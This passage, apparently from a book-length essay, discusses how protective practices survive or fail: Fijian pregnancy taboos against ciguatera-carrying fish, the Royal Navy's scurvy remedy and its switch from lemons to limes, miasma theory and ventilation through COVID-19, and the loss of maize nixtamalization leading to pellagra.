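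If the taboos work, pregnant women should have far fewer poisonings than usual from barracuda and moray eel, and about as many as usual from the fish they are allowed to eat. The published rates combine all fish, so they can't be used to check this. The study also measured only the mothers' illnesses, so the benefit to their babies is inferred from medical case reports.

Even with these doubts, the taboos probably protect women from ciguatera, because they ban the fish that carry the most toxin, such as barracuda, and allow most others. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

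### Whom women learn it from

The researchers asked women, "How did you learn about what foods to avoid while pregnant?" They avoided asking from whom, so that women could cite their own experience. Only 4% did so, and all of them mentioned other people too. Across the three villages, 77% said they had learned from their mothers, 61% from their grandmothers and 37% from their mothers-in-law.

In two of the villages, 23% also named a *yalewa vuku*, or wise woman, and 31% named elders. Wise women have no formal office, but people respect them for their knowledge of birth, child care and medicinal plants. When the researchers asked everyone over seven in those two villages who the wise women were, people agreed to a surprising extent. They named 61 people, but only three received more than 25 nominations, and one woman received 60, nearly twice as many as anyone else. Older women and those reputed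 to know medicinal plants received more nominations.

Henrich and Henrich interpret this as the two-stage learning that Henrich also relied on in the dispute over Tasmania, in which people learn first from their family and then, if need be, from someone more expert. Once nearly everybody has the right taboos, few women need to change anything, so most will say they learned at home. Prestige bias still has a modest but important role, because the occasional correction from a wise woman stops small errors from building up over the generations.

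But the evidence for that job comes from 44 women in two villages. In the third, Bukama, nobody mentioned wise women, so across all three villages about one woman in seven did. Yet Bukama's women kept the same taboos. Henrich and Henrich suspect that a luxury hotel, which opened there in 1992 and employed about three-quarters of the adults, made people respect business success more than traditional knowledge. If they are right, the taboos in Bukama should drift away from the toxic fish over the next few generations. If the taboos stay the same, families may be able to preserve them without wise women.

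The researchers measured a woman's knowledge by how many neighbours called her knowledgeable, and nobody tested whether the wise women knew more than other women about fish or plants. The link between knowledge and prestige is therefore a link between two kinds of reputation. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their account works only if learners tend to pick out women with better practices.

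### How the taboo could have begun

The study covers how women keep the taboos going, but the taboos are much older. An anthropologist recorded pregnancy taboos on turtle and moray eel at the opposite end of Fiji in the early 1930s, under almost the same Fijian name. Henrich and Henrich think the taboos developed through selection, as women with better taboos had healthier families and other women copied them.

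The benefit may be too small for copying successful women to favour the taboo strongly. By their rates, a village with ten pregnancies a year that gave up the taboo would have about one extra case of poisoning in pregnancy every five years, and the baby might be fine. This supports their point that a woman can't learn the rule from her own experience. But it also means a woman who ignored the rule would usually look as healthy and successful as her neighbours.

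A woman who helped at many births would have had a better chance of noticing. Without the taboo, she would hear of about ten poisonings in every 200 pregnancies, and she might remember the ones that ended badly. If the taboos began with such women, their observations explain much of what the theory attributes to selection.

The villagers have a name, *ika gaga*, for poisonous fish, and it covers moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper. Anyone who knew that these fish sometimes make adults ill could have guessed that they were bad for a baby. Henrich and Henrich reply that the taboo also covers sharks and turtles, which the villagers don't count as poisonous. Many women describe the remaining forbidden fish as "sliced fish", meaning those so big that they need cutting up with a bush knife. Size is a rough but useful guide to a toxin that builds up in large predators, and a woman can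 follow it without knowing why it works.

### What the women say it is for

The women broadly agree that forbidden fish can harm the baby, but not on how. Some said shark gives a baby rough skin or moray eel gives it smelly joints. Many said they did not know, because they had never known anyone to eat the fish while pregnant, and a few said nothing would happen. Although 68% of mothers could name a case or two in which breaking a taboo had done harm, many told the same stories with different details. Most of the forbidden species did not appear in any story.

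Henrich and Henrich conclude that women learn the taboo first and hear the stories later. This seems right, because people who had reasoned from cases would agree more about the harm than about which fish to avoid, whereas the women agree more about the fish. Most said the community would be angry with a woman who ate the fish, and someone would scold her or explain that she could hurt the baby. They did not expect the gods to punish her.

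So the women partly understand the taboo, just as the Tukanoan cooks partly understand why they process cassava. The women know that the taboo protects the baby and that some of the fish can poison people, but not what the poison is or how it reaches the child.

### Harmless foods that some women avoid

A minority of women also avoided foods that were safe. In pregnancy 37% avoided octopus, about a fifth avoided porcupine fish (which is safe if the cook prepares it properly), freshwater eel or the meat of land animals, and about 13% avoided spices. Some of the women said that spices upset nursing babies, which some Western doctors also believe. Henrich and Henrich explain most of the other mistakes by the way people think about animals:

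- **Meat.** Meat carries more parasites and germs than plants do, so people may have evolved to accept warnings about meat easily. Almost everyone who avoided land meat meant pork, while the women who craved meat wanted beef.
- **Freshwater eel.** A woman who has heard mixed advice about freshwater eels may extend the strong taboo on moray eels to them. In a separate task, 55 adults did judge the two eels to be similar. The same reasoning may lead from puffer fish, which people always avoid, to porcupine fish.
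- **Octopus.** People are wary of animals that are hard to classify. Asked what kind of animal a squid or octopus is, 44% of adults said a fish, 39% said another kind of animal, and 15% did not know.

To test the explanation for eels, the researchers reasoned that women unsure about freshwater eels would also be unsure about other foods. Women who called freshwater eels taboo did agree less with the usual answers on the rest of the checklist (87% against 93%). But cautious women who called many foods taboo would also produce this result, even if they had never thought about moray eels. *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati* suggests another explanation for the octopus taboo. A senior health worker in Kiribati, another Pacific island country, said that women there avoid octopus so that the baby won't be bald.

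If women mistakenly extend a taboo from one eel to another, their ancestors may have extended it from barracuda to shark in the same way and been right by luck. Henrich and Henrich explain the accurate taboos by selection and the inaccurate ones by habits of thought, but both processes could have contributed to either kind.

### Food taboos elsewhere

Henrich and Henrich chose these taboos because they already suspected that people who ate so much reef fish had a problem with ciguatera. This was a sensible way to look for a protective custom, but it doesn't show how many food taboos protect people. Meyer-Rochow (2009), in *Food taboos*, reviews customs from several continents and concludes that no single theory explains them. Some protect health, while others conserve a resource, hold a group together, or serve the powerful. In mid-west Nigeria, for example, parents kept meat and eggs from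 children, believing these foods would make them steal, and the taboos mainly benefited the men.

Meyer-Rochow also reports that pregnant women on the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, avoid fish that hide in or cling to coral because they believe eating them might make the birth difficult. Henrich and Henrich count a very similar rule from New Guinea as a parallel to the Fijian taboo, since it would cover moray eels. The islanders' reason suggests that such a rule could instead have spread because a clinging fish reminds people of a baby that won't come out, in which case any protection it gives against ciguatera would be accidental.

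Similar rules exist far from any reef. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* reports that pregnant Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large, carnivorous and sharp-toothed fish, which they associate with illness caused by the spirits that protect water animals. The study suggests that the rule may limit exposure to pesticides and heavy metals, which build up in predators. But pesticides are too recent to explain an old custom, and testing the suggestion would require measuring what the fish contain and what the women eat.

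*Food taboos during pregnancy* (Maggiulli, Rufo and colleagues, 2022) sorts 263 taboos from 32 studies by the reasons people gave for them. About 24% concerned a big baby or a difficult birth, and 37% concerned other physical problems such as miscarriage. The other 39%, such as those based on the belief that a child will take on an animal's character, had no clear connection with a physical danger. Worries about big babies accounted for 33% of taboos among farming peoples and 1% among others, and farming peoples often blamed starchy or processed foods. Maggiulli and colleagues note that obstructed labour is a major cause of death among mothers in many of these regions, so the worry is realistic. But they compared people's fears and did not test whether avoiding the foods made births safer. They also left out taboos without a clearly stated reason, including some from Fiji, and so excluded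 the practices whose followers can say least about them.

Placek, Madhivanan and Hagen (2017), in *Innate food aversions and culturally transmitted food taboos in pregnant women*, interviewed 102 pregnant women in rural south-west India. The women avoided foods they believed would cause a miscarriage or otherwise harm the foetus, and these were mostly not the foods that disgusted them. Henrich and Henrich also found that the fish taboos did not match the foods that disgusted women in early pregnancy. So in both places the taboos seem to come from more than nausea. The Indian study shows that women follow the taboos to protect the baby, but not that the forbidden foods would have harmed it.

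Other taboos deprive women of food they need. Placek and colleagues cite research in the Congo basin, where taboos reduced some people's calories by up to 9%, particularly among pregnant women. *Food taboo practices and associated factors among pregnant women in Ethiopia* reports that over a third of pregnant women in the country follow food taboos. The forbidden foods include dairy products, fruit, vegetables, meat, eggs and honey. Women there fear that the baby will grow too large to deliver, or that food will stick to its body. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* contrasts the Fijian result with evidence that such taboos leave mothers and foetuses undernourished.

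*Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* describes fishing villages in eastern Indonesia where women learn seafood taboos in much the same way as Fijian women do. Mothers teach their daughters which seafood to avoid, and people say that a woman who eats it is disobeying her mother. Breastfeeding women avoid shellfish, parrotfish and rabbitfish, and mothers keep fish from infants in case it upsets their stomachs. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child had none. Parrotfish can carry ciguatera, so part of the custom may be useful, but young children also miss out on some of the most nutritious food their families have.

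## Right practices held up by wrong theories: scurvy and fresh air

The women of Yasawa gave different reasons for avoiding the same fish, so their explanations probably did little to shape the taboo. Explanations matter more when circumstances change and people have to decide what counts as the same practice. Lemon juice is sour, comes from a citrus fruit and contains vitamin C. Only the vitamin prevents scurvy, but a sailor in 1800 could not have known that. If he thought the sourness prevented the disease, he would have accepted any sour drink as a substitute.

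A false theory can therefore ruin a useful practice by making a bad substitute look acceptable. When the substitute fails, people who think the two are equivalent conclude that the practice never worked. People may also abandon a working practice after learning that the theory behind it is false. British sailors lost a cure for scurvy mostly in the first way, while doctors who stopped worrying about stale air came closer to the second.

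### Lind's trial and Lind's theory

People who eat no vitamin C for several months develop scurvy. Their gums swell and bleed, their teeth loosen, old wounds reopen, and eventually they die. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) cites an estimate that scurvy killed over two million sailors in the age of sail. *The Conquest of Scurvy* (Lloyd, 1963) says that 1,051 of the 1,955 men who set out in 1740 on Commodore George Anson's voyage round the world died, nearly all from scurvy.

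Some sailors had long known a cure for scurvy. In *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953), Harriette Chick, who studied the disease at the Lister Institute in London, describes a fleet of four ships that left England for the East in 1600. She writes that the crew of one ship drank lemon juice daily and stayed well, while 105 men on the other three died of scurvy.

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, chose 12 patients with scurvy whose cases were as alike as he could manage. He housed them together, fed them the same food and gave each pair a different daily treatment:

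- a quart of cider
- elixir of vitriol, a medicine containing sulphuric acid
- vinegar
- half a pint of sea water
- two oranges and a lemon
- a paste of garlic, mustard and other ingredients, with barley water soured with tamarind

The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, and the other was well enough to nurse the rest.

The trial also gave evidence against the idea that acids cure scurvy. In *Excerpt from James Lind* (American Revolution Institute, 2023), Lind says that the men who gargled with vitriol had cleaner mouths, but that swallowing it did nothing for their other symptoms. He saw no remarkable change in the men who took vinegar.

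Lind thought fruit and vegetables could prevent and cure scurvy, but he did not think that lacking them was its main cause. Hemilä points out that Lind blamed the disease mainly on damp air, and that the trial takes up three pages of a book of about 350. Lind argued that armies in ancient sieges had gone without vegetables for months, yet no ancient writer described scurvy among them. He also argued that many Scottish Highlanders ate no greens for half the year and seldom fell ill.

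Lind's advice about fruit was also partly wrong. Fresh juice spoils at sea, so he told ships to carry a concentrate, or "rob", made by heating the juice for hours in a bath of nearly boiling water. The heat destroyed much of the vitamin C. For this reason Ulrich Tröhler, in a commentary for the James Lind Library, finds it unsurprising that later observers saw no benefit from the rob. Lind's readers who tested the rob had good reason to think they were testing lemons.

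### A cure without a theory

The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its fleet only in 1795, partly because physicians expected a remedy to come with a theory. Johann Bachstrom, a physician in Holland, had written in 1734 that scurvy came only from a lack of fresh vegetable food. Hemilä cites a historian's view that this failed to impress leading doctors because Bachstrom explained one disease in isolation and said nothing about disease in general. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, after Lind's trial sailors and naval surgeons trusted what they had seen, while physicians on shore dismissed it as anecdote that fitted no known theory.

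Malt did have a theory behind it. Sir John Pringle, the president of the Royal Society, believed that scurvy was a kind of rotting inside the body that fermenting foods could correct. An Irish doctor, David Macbride, recommended wort, an infusion of malt, on the same grounds. Malt was also cheap and easy to store, but Lloyd says it contains only a trace of vitamin C. Captain James Cook carried it on his voyages and lost no one to scurvy, but he also carried sauerkraut and other remedies and took on fresh vegetables whenever he could, so his success could not show which of them worked. He told Pringle that he had no great opinion of the lemon rob.

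Numerical evidence eventually outweighed the theory. In the 1790s a ship carrying lemon juice sailed from England to Madras without scurvy, a voyage of 23 weeks according to Chick and 19 according to the James Lind Library. The naval physician Gilbert Blane, by then one of the commissioners responsible for sick seamen, helped persuade the Admiralty to issue lemon juice in 1795. Chick reports that the navy's hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and a total of two from 1806 to 1810.

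### From lemons to limes

The navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes in about 1860. The best evidence that this made the remedy ineffective is in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (Chick and Smith, 1918). Animal experiments showed that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice had no effect. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily dose of fresh lime juice and recovered on the same dose of lemon juice.

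The navy's daily ration was one ounce of juice, and an adult needs roughly 10 mg of vitamin C a day to prevent scurvy. Lloyd's table gives about 40 mg in three ounces of lemon juice and 20 mg in three ounces of lime juice, so the ration would supply about 13 mg from lemons or 7 mg from limes. If limes have only a quarter of the potency of lemons, as the animal experiments suggested, the lime ration would supply about 3 mg. These figures are rough, since juice varies and loses vitamin C in storage, but they show how an ounce of lemon juice could be just enough and an ounce of lime juice too little.

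In the usual story, the navy switched from lemons to limes because it believed that acid cured scurvy and that limes were more acidic. The BBC's *James Lind* credits Lind with the idea and says it led the Admiralty to try cheaper limes. Maciej Cegłowski also mentions the belief in a popular 2010 essay on his site Idle Words, but he thinks the main motive was to buy from British plantations. Lloyd finds it hard to give the exact reason, and suggests the lower price and a botanical name that made the lime sound medicinal. Lind is also an odd source for the belief, given his results with vitriol and vinegar. The belief probably made limes look acceptable, but there is little evidence that the navy bought them because of it.

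Sailors and officials used "lime juice" for the juice of either fruit, which also contributed to the mistake. A naval officer who knew nothing of acids and simply followed the rule to serve lime juice every day would still have made the mistake, unless the rule had specified which fruit to use.

Nobody noticed for about 15 years. Steamships had shortened voyages, and scurvy takes four to eight months to appear on a bad diet, so few sailors were away from fresh food long enough to need the juice. In 1875 George Nares took two ships, the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice. By the end of the first winter his men were suffering badly from scurvy. An official inquiry could not explain it, because an earlier Arctic ship, the *Investigator*, had been almost free of scurvy for more than two years. Chick and Smith's historical study found that the *Investigator*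 had carried lemon juice.

According to a notice of his book, *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859), the *Investigator*'s surgeon, Alexander Armstrong, attributed the crew's long health to hygiene, including dry decks, daily pumping of the bilges, and pure, dry air below. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) says that Armstrong also stressed the juice. But a reader who followed his advice could have kept the air clean and thought the kind of juice didn't matter.

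### Tainted meat

After Nares, doctors had good reason to doubt lime juice, since the juice they had was useless. On another Arctic expedition, to Franz Josef Land in 1894–97, men who ate fresh bear meat and took no lime juice stayed healthy, while the ship's crew, who ate tinned and salted meat and took lime juice daily, got scurvy. Reginald Koettlitz, the expedition's doctor, concluded that the benefit of so-called antiscorbutics was "a delusion" and that scurvy came from ptomaine, a poison that bacteria supposedly produced in slightly tainted meat.

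The ptomaine theory was wrong but gave some correct advice. Fresh meat contains vitamin C, so people who ate it to avoid ptomaine protected themselves. The theory also fitted the success of bacteriology with other diseases, and the surgeon Joseph Lister, then president of the Royal Society, took it seriously. A paper read to the society shortly before Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition claimed that neither lime juice nor fresh vegetables could prevent or cure scurvy. Yet *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) calls the opposite view, that daily lime juice had ended the disease at sea, a long-standing "article of medical faith". Both sides were arguing about lime juice, but the evidence for the cure came from lemons.

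Scott's expedition of 1901–04 tried hard to avoid bad meat. Armston-Sheret reports that an inspector rejected 165 of the 450 cases of tinned food from the main supplier. In Antarctica the two doctors examined every tin as it was opened, smelling the meat and tasting the milk. Scurvy still broke out in October 1902.

Koettlitz, the senior doctor, blamed tainted meat and recommended fresh seal. His colleague Edward Wilson suspected the damp from the spring thaw. Scott acted on both theories. He had the ship cleaned and aired, encouraged exercise, and replaced tinned meat with seal. Cegłowski adds that Koettlitz grew enough watercress under a skylight for one meal. The scurvy went away, but so many things had changed at once that nobody could tell why. The cleaning showed that the ship had not been very dirty or damp, so Wilson gave up his theory and reluctantly blamed the tins, though he knew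 the doctors had never approved a suspicious one.

Believers in ptomaine could always explain a failure. If men who ate carefully inspected meat still got scurvy, perhaps an amount of poison too small to smell or taste was enough. Scott drew roughly this conclusion and decided to replace preserved meat on sledging journeys as well. Fresh seal was too heavy to carry, so he had it boiled repeatedly to drive off the water. This made sense under his theory, because the meat was fresh when it went into the pot, but boiling destroyed the vitamin C. On the long southern journey that followed, Scott, Wilson and Ernest Shackleton all developed scurvy, and Shackleton barely got back.

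Scott's ration for his last journey, to the South Pole in 1911–12, contained biscuit, dried meat, butter, sugar, tea and cocoa, and no vitamin C. Edward Evans, who led the last group sent back, nearly died of scurvy. Chick thinks there is little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died. Cegłowski calls the evidence strong but circumstantial, which seems fairer, since neither Scott nor Wilson recorded scurvy and the men were also cold, hungry and exhausted. Chick contrasts them with Augustine Courtauld, who spent seven months alone on the Greenland ice in 1930–31. His only vitamin C came from a dessertspoonful a day of carefully preserved lemon juice, and he stayed in perfect health.

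### Guinea pigs and vitamin C

The Norwegian government had asked Axel Holst to investigate an illness among its sailors. In 1907 he and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs fed only on grain died of something very like human scurvy, and that fresh cabbage, carrots or fruit juice protected them. They were lucky to have chosen guinea pigs, which, like people, cannot make their own vitamin C. Most mammals can, including rats, so the same experiment on rats would probably have found nothing.

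Researchers could use guinea pigs to measure how well each food prevented scurvy without first agreeing on a theory. Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute fed groups of the animals graded doses to find the smallest that prevented the disease. Raw cabbage was about as good as lemon juice, weight for weight, but cabbage dried at low heat and stored for two or three weeks lost over 93% of its value. This explained a disaster that doctors had forgotten, in which an Austrian army doctor in the early eighteenth century received a large supply of dried herbs for soldiers with scurvy, and thousands died because the herbs were useless. During the First World War, British officials still added dried herbs to soup cubes in the hope of preventing scurvy.

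The experiments did not convince everyone at once. In 1917 Elmer McCollum, a leading American nutrition scientist, concluded from his own guinea pig experiments that constipation caused scurvy and that orange juice worked as a laxative. Hemilä lists him among the eminent people who held false theories of scurvy after Lind's trial. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C in 1928 without knowing what it was, and in 1932 showed that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs.

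The theories differed mainly in the substitutes they made acceptable:

| What people thought caused or cured scurvy | What they accepted as protection | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acid cures it | Vinegar, vitriol, limes | Little or no protection |
| Rotting inside the body causes it | Malt wort | Almost no vitamin C |
| Damp, stale air causes it | Dry, well-ventilated decks | No effect on scurvy |
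| Tainted meat causes it | Fresh seal, but also inspected tins and boiled seal | Only fresh meat protected |
| Lack of a substance in fresh food causes it | Lemons, cabbage, sprouted peas | Protection that animal tests could check |

A true theory of one disease can also do harm when people apply it without considering other diseases. In the late nineteenth century, parents and dairies began heating cow's milk to kill germs. This made the milk much safer but destroyed its small amount of vitamin C, and babies fed on it got scurvy. Chick says the disease became more common as the heating became more thorough. The solution was to keep heating the milk and give the babies orange juice. Doctors could find this solution only once they treated infection and scurvy as separate problems.

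### Sewers, wards and bad smells

Fresh air has a similar history, but it lost its main support when people adopted a better theory. In the mid-nineteenth century many British doctors and reformers believed in miasma, a poison in the air from rotting matter and crowded bodies. The civil servant Edwin Chadwick, whose 1842 report on living conditions helped start the sanitary movement, told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that "all smell is disease". He wanted drains, piped water and sewers to carry filth away from people's homes.

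Much of this was good advice for the wrong reason. Cholera and typhoid spread mainly through water and food contaminated with faeces, so sewers that take the faeces away protect people whatever the engineers believe about smells. Malaria gets its name from the Italian *mal'aria*, bad air, and people who drained foul-smelling marshes also destroyed the breeding places of the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

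But someone who wants to get rid of a smell may just move its source elsewhere. In the late 1840s London's sewer commissioners, with Chadwick a leading member, flushed sewage from under people's homes into the Thames, from which water companies drew drinking water. About 14,000 Londoners died in the cholera epidemic of 1848–49, though nobody can say how many of those deaths the flushing caused. When the physician John Snow argued that cholera spread through water, and traced many deaths in 1854 to a single street pump in Soho, official investigators preferred to blame the air.

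Florence Nightingale applied the same theory to hospitals. Her first rule in *Notes on Nursing* (1859) is to keep the patient's air as pure as the air outside without chilling him. She favoured long wards with high ceilings, windows on both sides and space between the beds. At the army hospital in Scutari, where she worked during the Crimean War, death rates fell from over 40% of patients in February 1855 to about 2% in June. But a sanitary commission had also cleaned the sewers and improved the water supply, and the army had begun to send fewer very sick men, so these figures do not isolate the effect of ventilation. Nightingale also doubted the common view of how diseases passed from person to person. She claimed to have seen smallpox arise in closed rooms where nobody could have caught it. A nurse who believed this might air a ward but see no need to isolate the first patient.

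Miasma theory also led to conflicting advice, because many believers feared cold, damp draughts as much as stale air. Armston-Sheret describes such a dispute on Scott's ship, where Wilson liked to open the skylights before breakfast and others protested by coming to the table in fur mitts. The officers argued until they agreed to air the cabin in the morning and then keep it shut. The theory implied that fresh air mattered, but they could not use it to work out how much they needed.

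### Why dilution works

An infected person breathes out tiny particles carrying germs, and some of these float for hours. In a closed room they build up, while in a ventilated room the incoming air dilutes them. Engineers often estimate the risk with the Wells–Riley equation:

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*Iqpt*/*Q*)

Here *P* is a person's chance of infection, *I* is the number of infected people in the room, *q* is how many infectious doses each breathes out per hour, *p* is how much air a person breathes per hour, *t* is the time in hours, and *Q* is the flow of clean air into the room. One dose is the amount that would infect about 63% of people if each inhaled that much on average.

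Suppose one infected patient breathes out 10 doses an hour and a visitor who breathes half a cubic metre of air an hour stays for eight hours. If 100 cubic metres of clean air enter the room each hour, the exponent is −(1 × 10 × 0.5 × 8)/100, or −0.4, and the visitor's risk is 33%. Doubling the air to 200 cubic metres cuts the risk to 18%, and doubling it again cuts it to about 10%. The equation assumes that the air in the room mixes evenly, so it is less reliable for someone sitting next to the patient. Nightingale's rule was therefore right for diseases that spread through the air, but it did nothing for cholera, and she could not tell from her theory which diseases fresh air would help prevent.

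### Charles Chapin and the fall of bad air

People kept opening their windows for a time after germ theory appeared. Armston-Sheret points out that ideas of hygiene suited both miasma theory and germ theory, since a clean, airy room seemed good whether the danger was a gas or a microbe. Tuberculosis patients went to open-air sanatoria well into the twentieth century, partly because of this overlap.

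The American health official Charles Chapin did much to change this. His 1910 book, *The Sources and Modes of Infection*, argued that people catch most diseases through direct contact with other people or by being close to them. *How did we get here*, a history of ideas about droplets and aerosols, says that the book guided public health officials for decades. Chapin's reputation rested partly on the success of his measures against contact infection at a new hospital in Providence, Rhode Island. He disdained the idea of airborne spread because he thought there was no good evidence for it and that worrying about it would distract people from preventing contact.

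Chapin was right to reject the idea that smells cause disease, and right that people, more than their surroundings, spread many infections. But *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* identifies an error in his reasoning about closeness. People near a patient get ill more often, and he took this as evidence that germs travel by touch or in droplets that quickly fall to the ground. Floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so airborne spread would produce the same pattern.

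The navy had replaced its scurvy remedy with a weaker one and seen it fail. Chapin's readers instead stopped treating air as important for most infections because they had dropped the theory behind that belief, without good tests of whether ventilation reduced infection. The engineer William Wells showed in the 1930s that small droplets dry out into particles that stay in the air. Around 1960, Richard Riley and his colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Baltimore to a chamber of guinea pigs, some of which caught the disease. Doctors came to accept that tuberculosis and measles were airborne but kept treating most other respiratory infections as spread by contact and nearby droplets.

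Ventilation continued, but its main purpose changed from health to comfort. American engineers in the 1890s had recommended about 30 cubic feet of outdoor air per person per minute, largely for health. After experiments in the 1930s, they based the rate on how much air would keep a room from smelling of people, which was usually less. In 1981, after the oil crises had made heating expensive, ASHRAE, the main American society of ventilation engineers, cut its minimum to 5 cubic feet in places without smoking. It raised this to 15 in 1989 after complaints about stuffy buildings. Comfort standards and fuel prices drove the cuts, though germ theory had made them easier.

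### COVID-19 and the return of ventilation

In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It first advised people to wash their hands, disinfect surfaces and keep at least one metre from others. In July, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise that the virus could spread through the air. By then, investigators had described outbreaks among singers and diners who had not all been close to the infected person. The WHO did not plainly tell the public until spring 2021 that people could catch the virus by breathing in floating particles, including in crowded or badly ventilated rooms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its advice at about the same time.

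Chapin's legacy only partly explains this delay. Officials were also short of masks, and some evidence was uncertain at first. But it mattered that they assumed infections normally spread by contact and droplets, and demanded proof of any other route. If they had treated ventilation as an easy precaution worth keeping until someone showed it was useless, they would have responded to the same uncertainty by telling people to open windows.

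In 2023 the CDC recommended aiming for at least five changes of clean air an hour in occupied rooms. That year ASHRAE also published Standard 241, on controlling infectious particles, which calls for 30 cubic feet of clean air per person per minute in offices when infection risk is higher, and more in classrooms. The office figure is about the same as the 1890s figure. The standard applies only where an owner or a government adopts it.

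Engineers now know what the air is for, so Standard 241 goes beyond the old rule and also counts air that has been filtered or disinfected with ultraviolet light towards the total. A Victorian who judged air by its smell might have rejected filtered air that still smelled of people and accepted a room where a strong scent covered the smell.

### When a false theory is worth having

A simple contrast between the two histories leaves things out. The belief that acidity cured scurvy helped the navy to accept limes, but cost and confusion over the word "lime" probably mattered as much. A better theory removed the medical reason for fresh air, but people kept up the practice for decades for other reasons.

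False theories sometimes help a practice spread. Lind's good trial made little impression for decades because he had no convincing theory to go with it, while Pringle was able to get malt onto ships with a bad one. In 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Members of Parliament, who met beside it and mostly feared the smell itself, quickly voted money for a great system of sewers. The sewers protected London from cholera by carrying sewage away from its drinking water, but a warning about invisible particles in the water might not have persuaded Parliament so fast. A memorable theory can also spread useless or harmful practices, such as bloodletting.

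A theory like this works as long as the feature people care about goes together with the real cause. Smell was a fair guide to sewage until engineers moved the sewage into the river. Sourness was a fair guide to vitamin C while lemon juice was the only sour drink on board. Freshness was a good guide to safe meat until Scott boiled the seal. In each case, people thought they knew what mattered, so they confidently made a change that got them into trouble. The students with written theories in the wheel experiments narrowed their search similarly, but they could immediately see each wheel's speed on a screen.

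Sailors on short steamship voyages had no such signal, which is why a useless ration could stay in use for 15 years. Someone who relies on a doubtful theory can compensate by testing each substitute against the original before the original disappears. The navy could have done this in 1860 without knowing anything about vitamins, by sending some ships on long voyages with lemons and others with limes. Lind had already shown how to run such a comparison, using 12 men over a fortnight.

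## Maize, rice terraces and nardoo: losses when a practice is dropped or left behind

The Royal Navy kept serving juice after changing the fruit, so nobody noticed that it had given up its remedy for scurvy. Other people have lost a protective practice more completely. Europeans took up maize but not the way Indigenous Americans cooked it. The Indonesian government told Balinese rice farmers to abandon their planting calendar. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ate nardoo, an Australian plant, without preparing it as local people did.

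### Cooking maize with lime or ash

Many Native American peoples cook maize with mineral lime or wood ash before grinding it, a process called nixtamalization. Maize contains niacin (vitamin B3), but most of it is chemically bound to other parts of the grain and passes through the body unused. Lime and ash make the cooking water alkaline, which breaks the bond. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which alkaline treatment freed between 8% and 65% of the niacin, so the benefit must vary widely with the maize or the method.

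The body can also make niacin from tryptophan, a component of the protein in milk and eggs. People who have these foods can eat untreated maize safely, but those who eat little besides the maize may develop pellagra. The disease inflames the skin, causes diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill. It takes about six months to develop in a healthy person and usually clears up within a few months on a better diet.

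Cooks did not need to know any of this to keep using lime, because anyone making tortillas can see that it also loosens the tough hulls and helps the ground maize hold together as dough. Europeans already had mills for hard grain and were used to eating porridge, so they would have had little reason to adopt the lime treatment along with the seed. This is a guess, since nobody recorded why they left it out.

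The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described pellagra in 1735, though some accounts give a later date, and an Italian doctor named it in 1771 after the rough skin it causes. It appeared in Italy, France, central Europe, Romania and Turkey as people there came to depend on maize. *Pellagrous encephalopathy presenting as alcohol withdrawal delirium* notes that doctors linked it to poverty and poor food from the start. But they were comparing sick people who lived on maize with healthy people who ate other things, so it was reasonable to suspect that maize was poisonous. It would have been more useful to compare the sick with people who lived on maize and stayed well, most of whom were in the Americas.

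### Pellagra in the American South

An epidemic of pellagra began in the southern United States in 1906. It first affected people in asylums, prisons and orphanages, and later sharecroppers and cotton-mill workers. American Heritage's *Forgotten Plague* gives estimates of 75,000 to 165,000 cases by 1915, perhaps 5% of them fatal. *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* (Clay, Schmick and Troesken, 2017) reports that the disease peaked in 1928, with about 230,000 cases and over 7,000 deaths a year.

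*Pellagra*, a history in German, estimates that there had been about three million cases of pellagra and 100,000 deaths by 1940. It also reports that 40% of 30,000 patients in South Carolina died in 1912. That would be 12,000 deaths, more than in the whole South at the peak, so the figure is probably wrong or describes only the sickest patients. Marks's *Epidemiologists Explain Pellagra* notes that about half of those who died in the epidemic were African American and more than two-thirds were women.

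Most doctors thought pellagra was an infection, because many victims lived in crowded conditions. In 1914 the US Public Health Service put Joseph Goldberger in charge of the investigation. He noticed that in the institutions with the most pellagra the staff did not get it, though they breathed the same air and were exposed to the same flies. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* reports that other researchers had already failed to pass the disease to animals or human volunteers by injecting or feeding them material from patients.

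Goldberger suspected that the food caused pellagra. To test this, he had two orphanages and another institution replace their maize-based meals with meat, milk and vegetables. The sick residents recovered and the healthy ones stayed well. In 1915 he also put eleven prisoners, who had volunteered in return for their release, on a maize-based diet, and several developed pellagra.

Many southern doctors were unconvinced. *Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) reports that doctors at a regional medical meeting that year did not accept the diet as a definite cure. Goldberger's colleague Allan Freeman read out the menu that had given the prisoners pellagra and said that nearly every poor person in the South ate the same food.

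*Bread and Pellagra* blames the disease on the fine flour from the new roller mills, because the doctor who wrote it had seen no pellagra before that flour arrived. He was right to suspect that a change in milling had something to do with the disease, but he was looking for something harmful in the food. He wanted to know what poison a lack of beef and eggs could possibly form, and thought Goldberger's diet worked only by making patients strong enough to throw the poison off.

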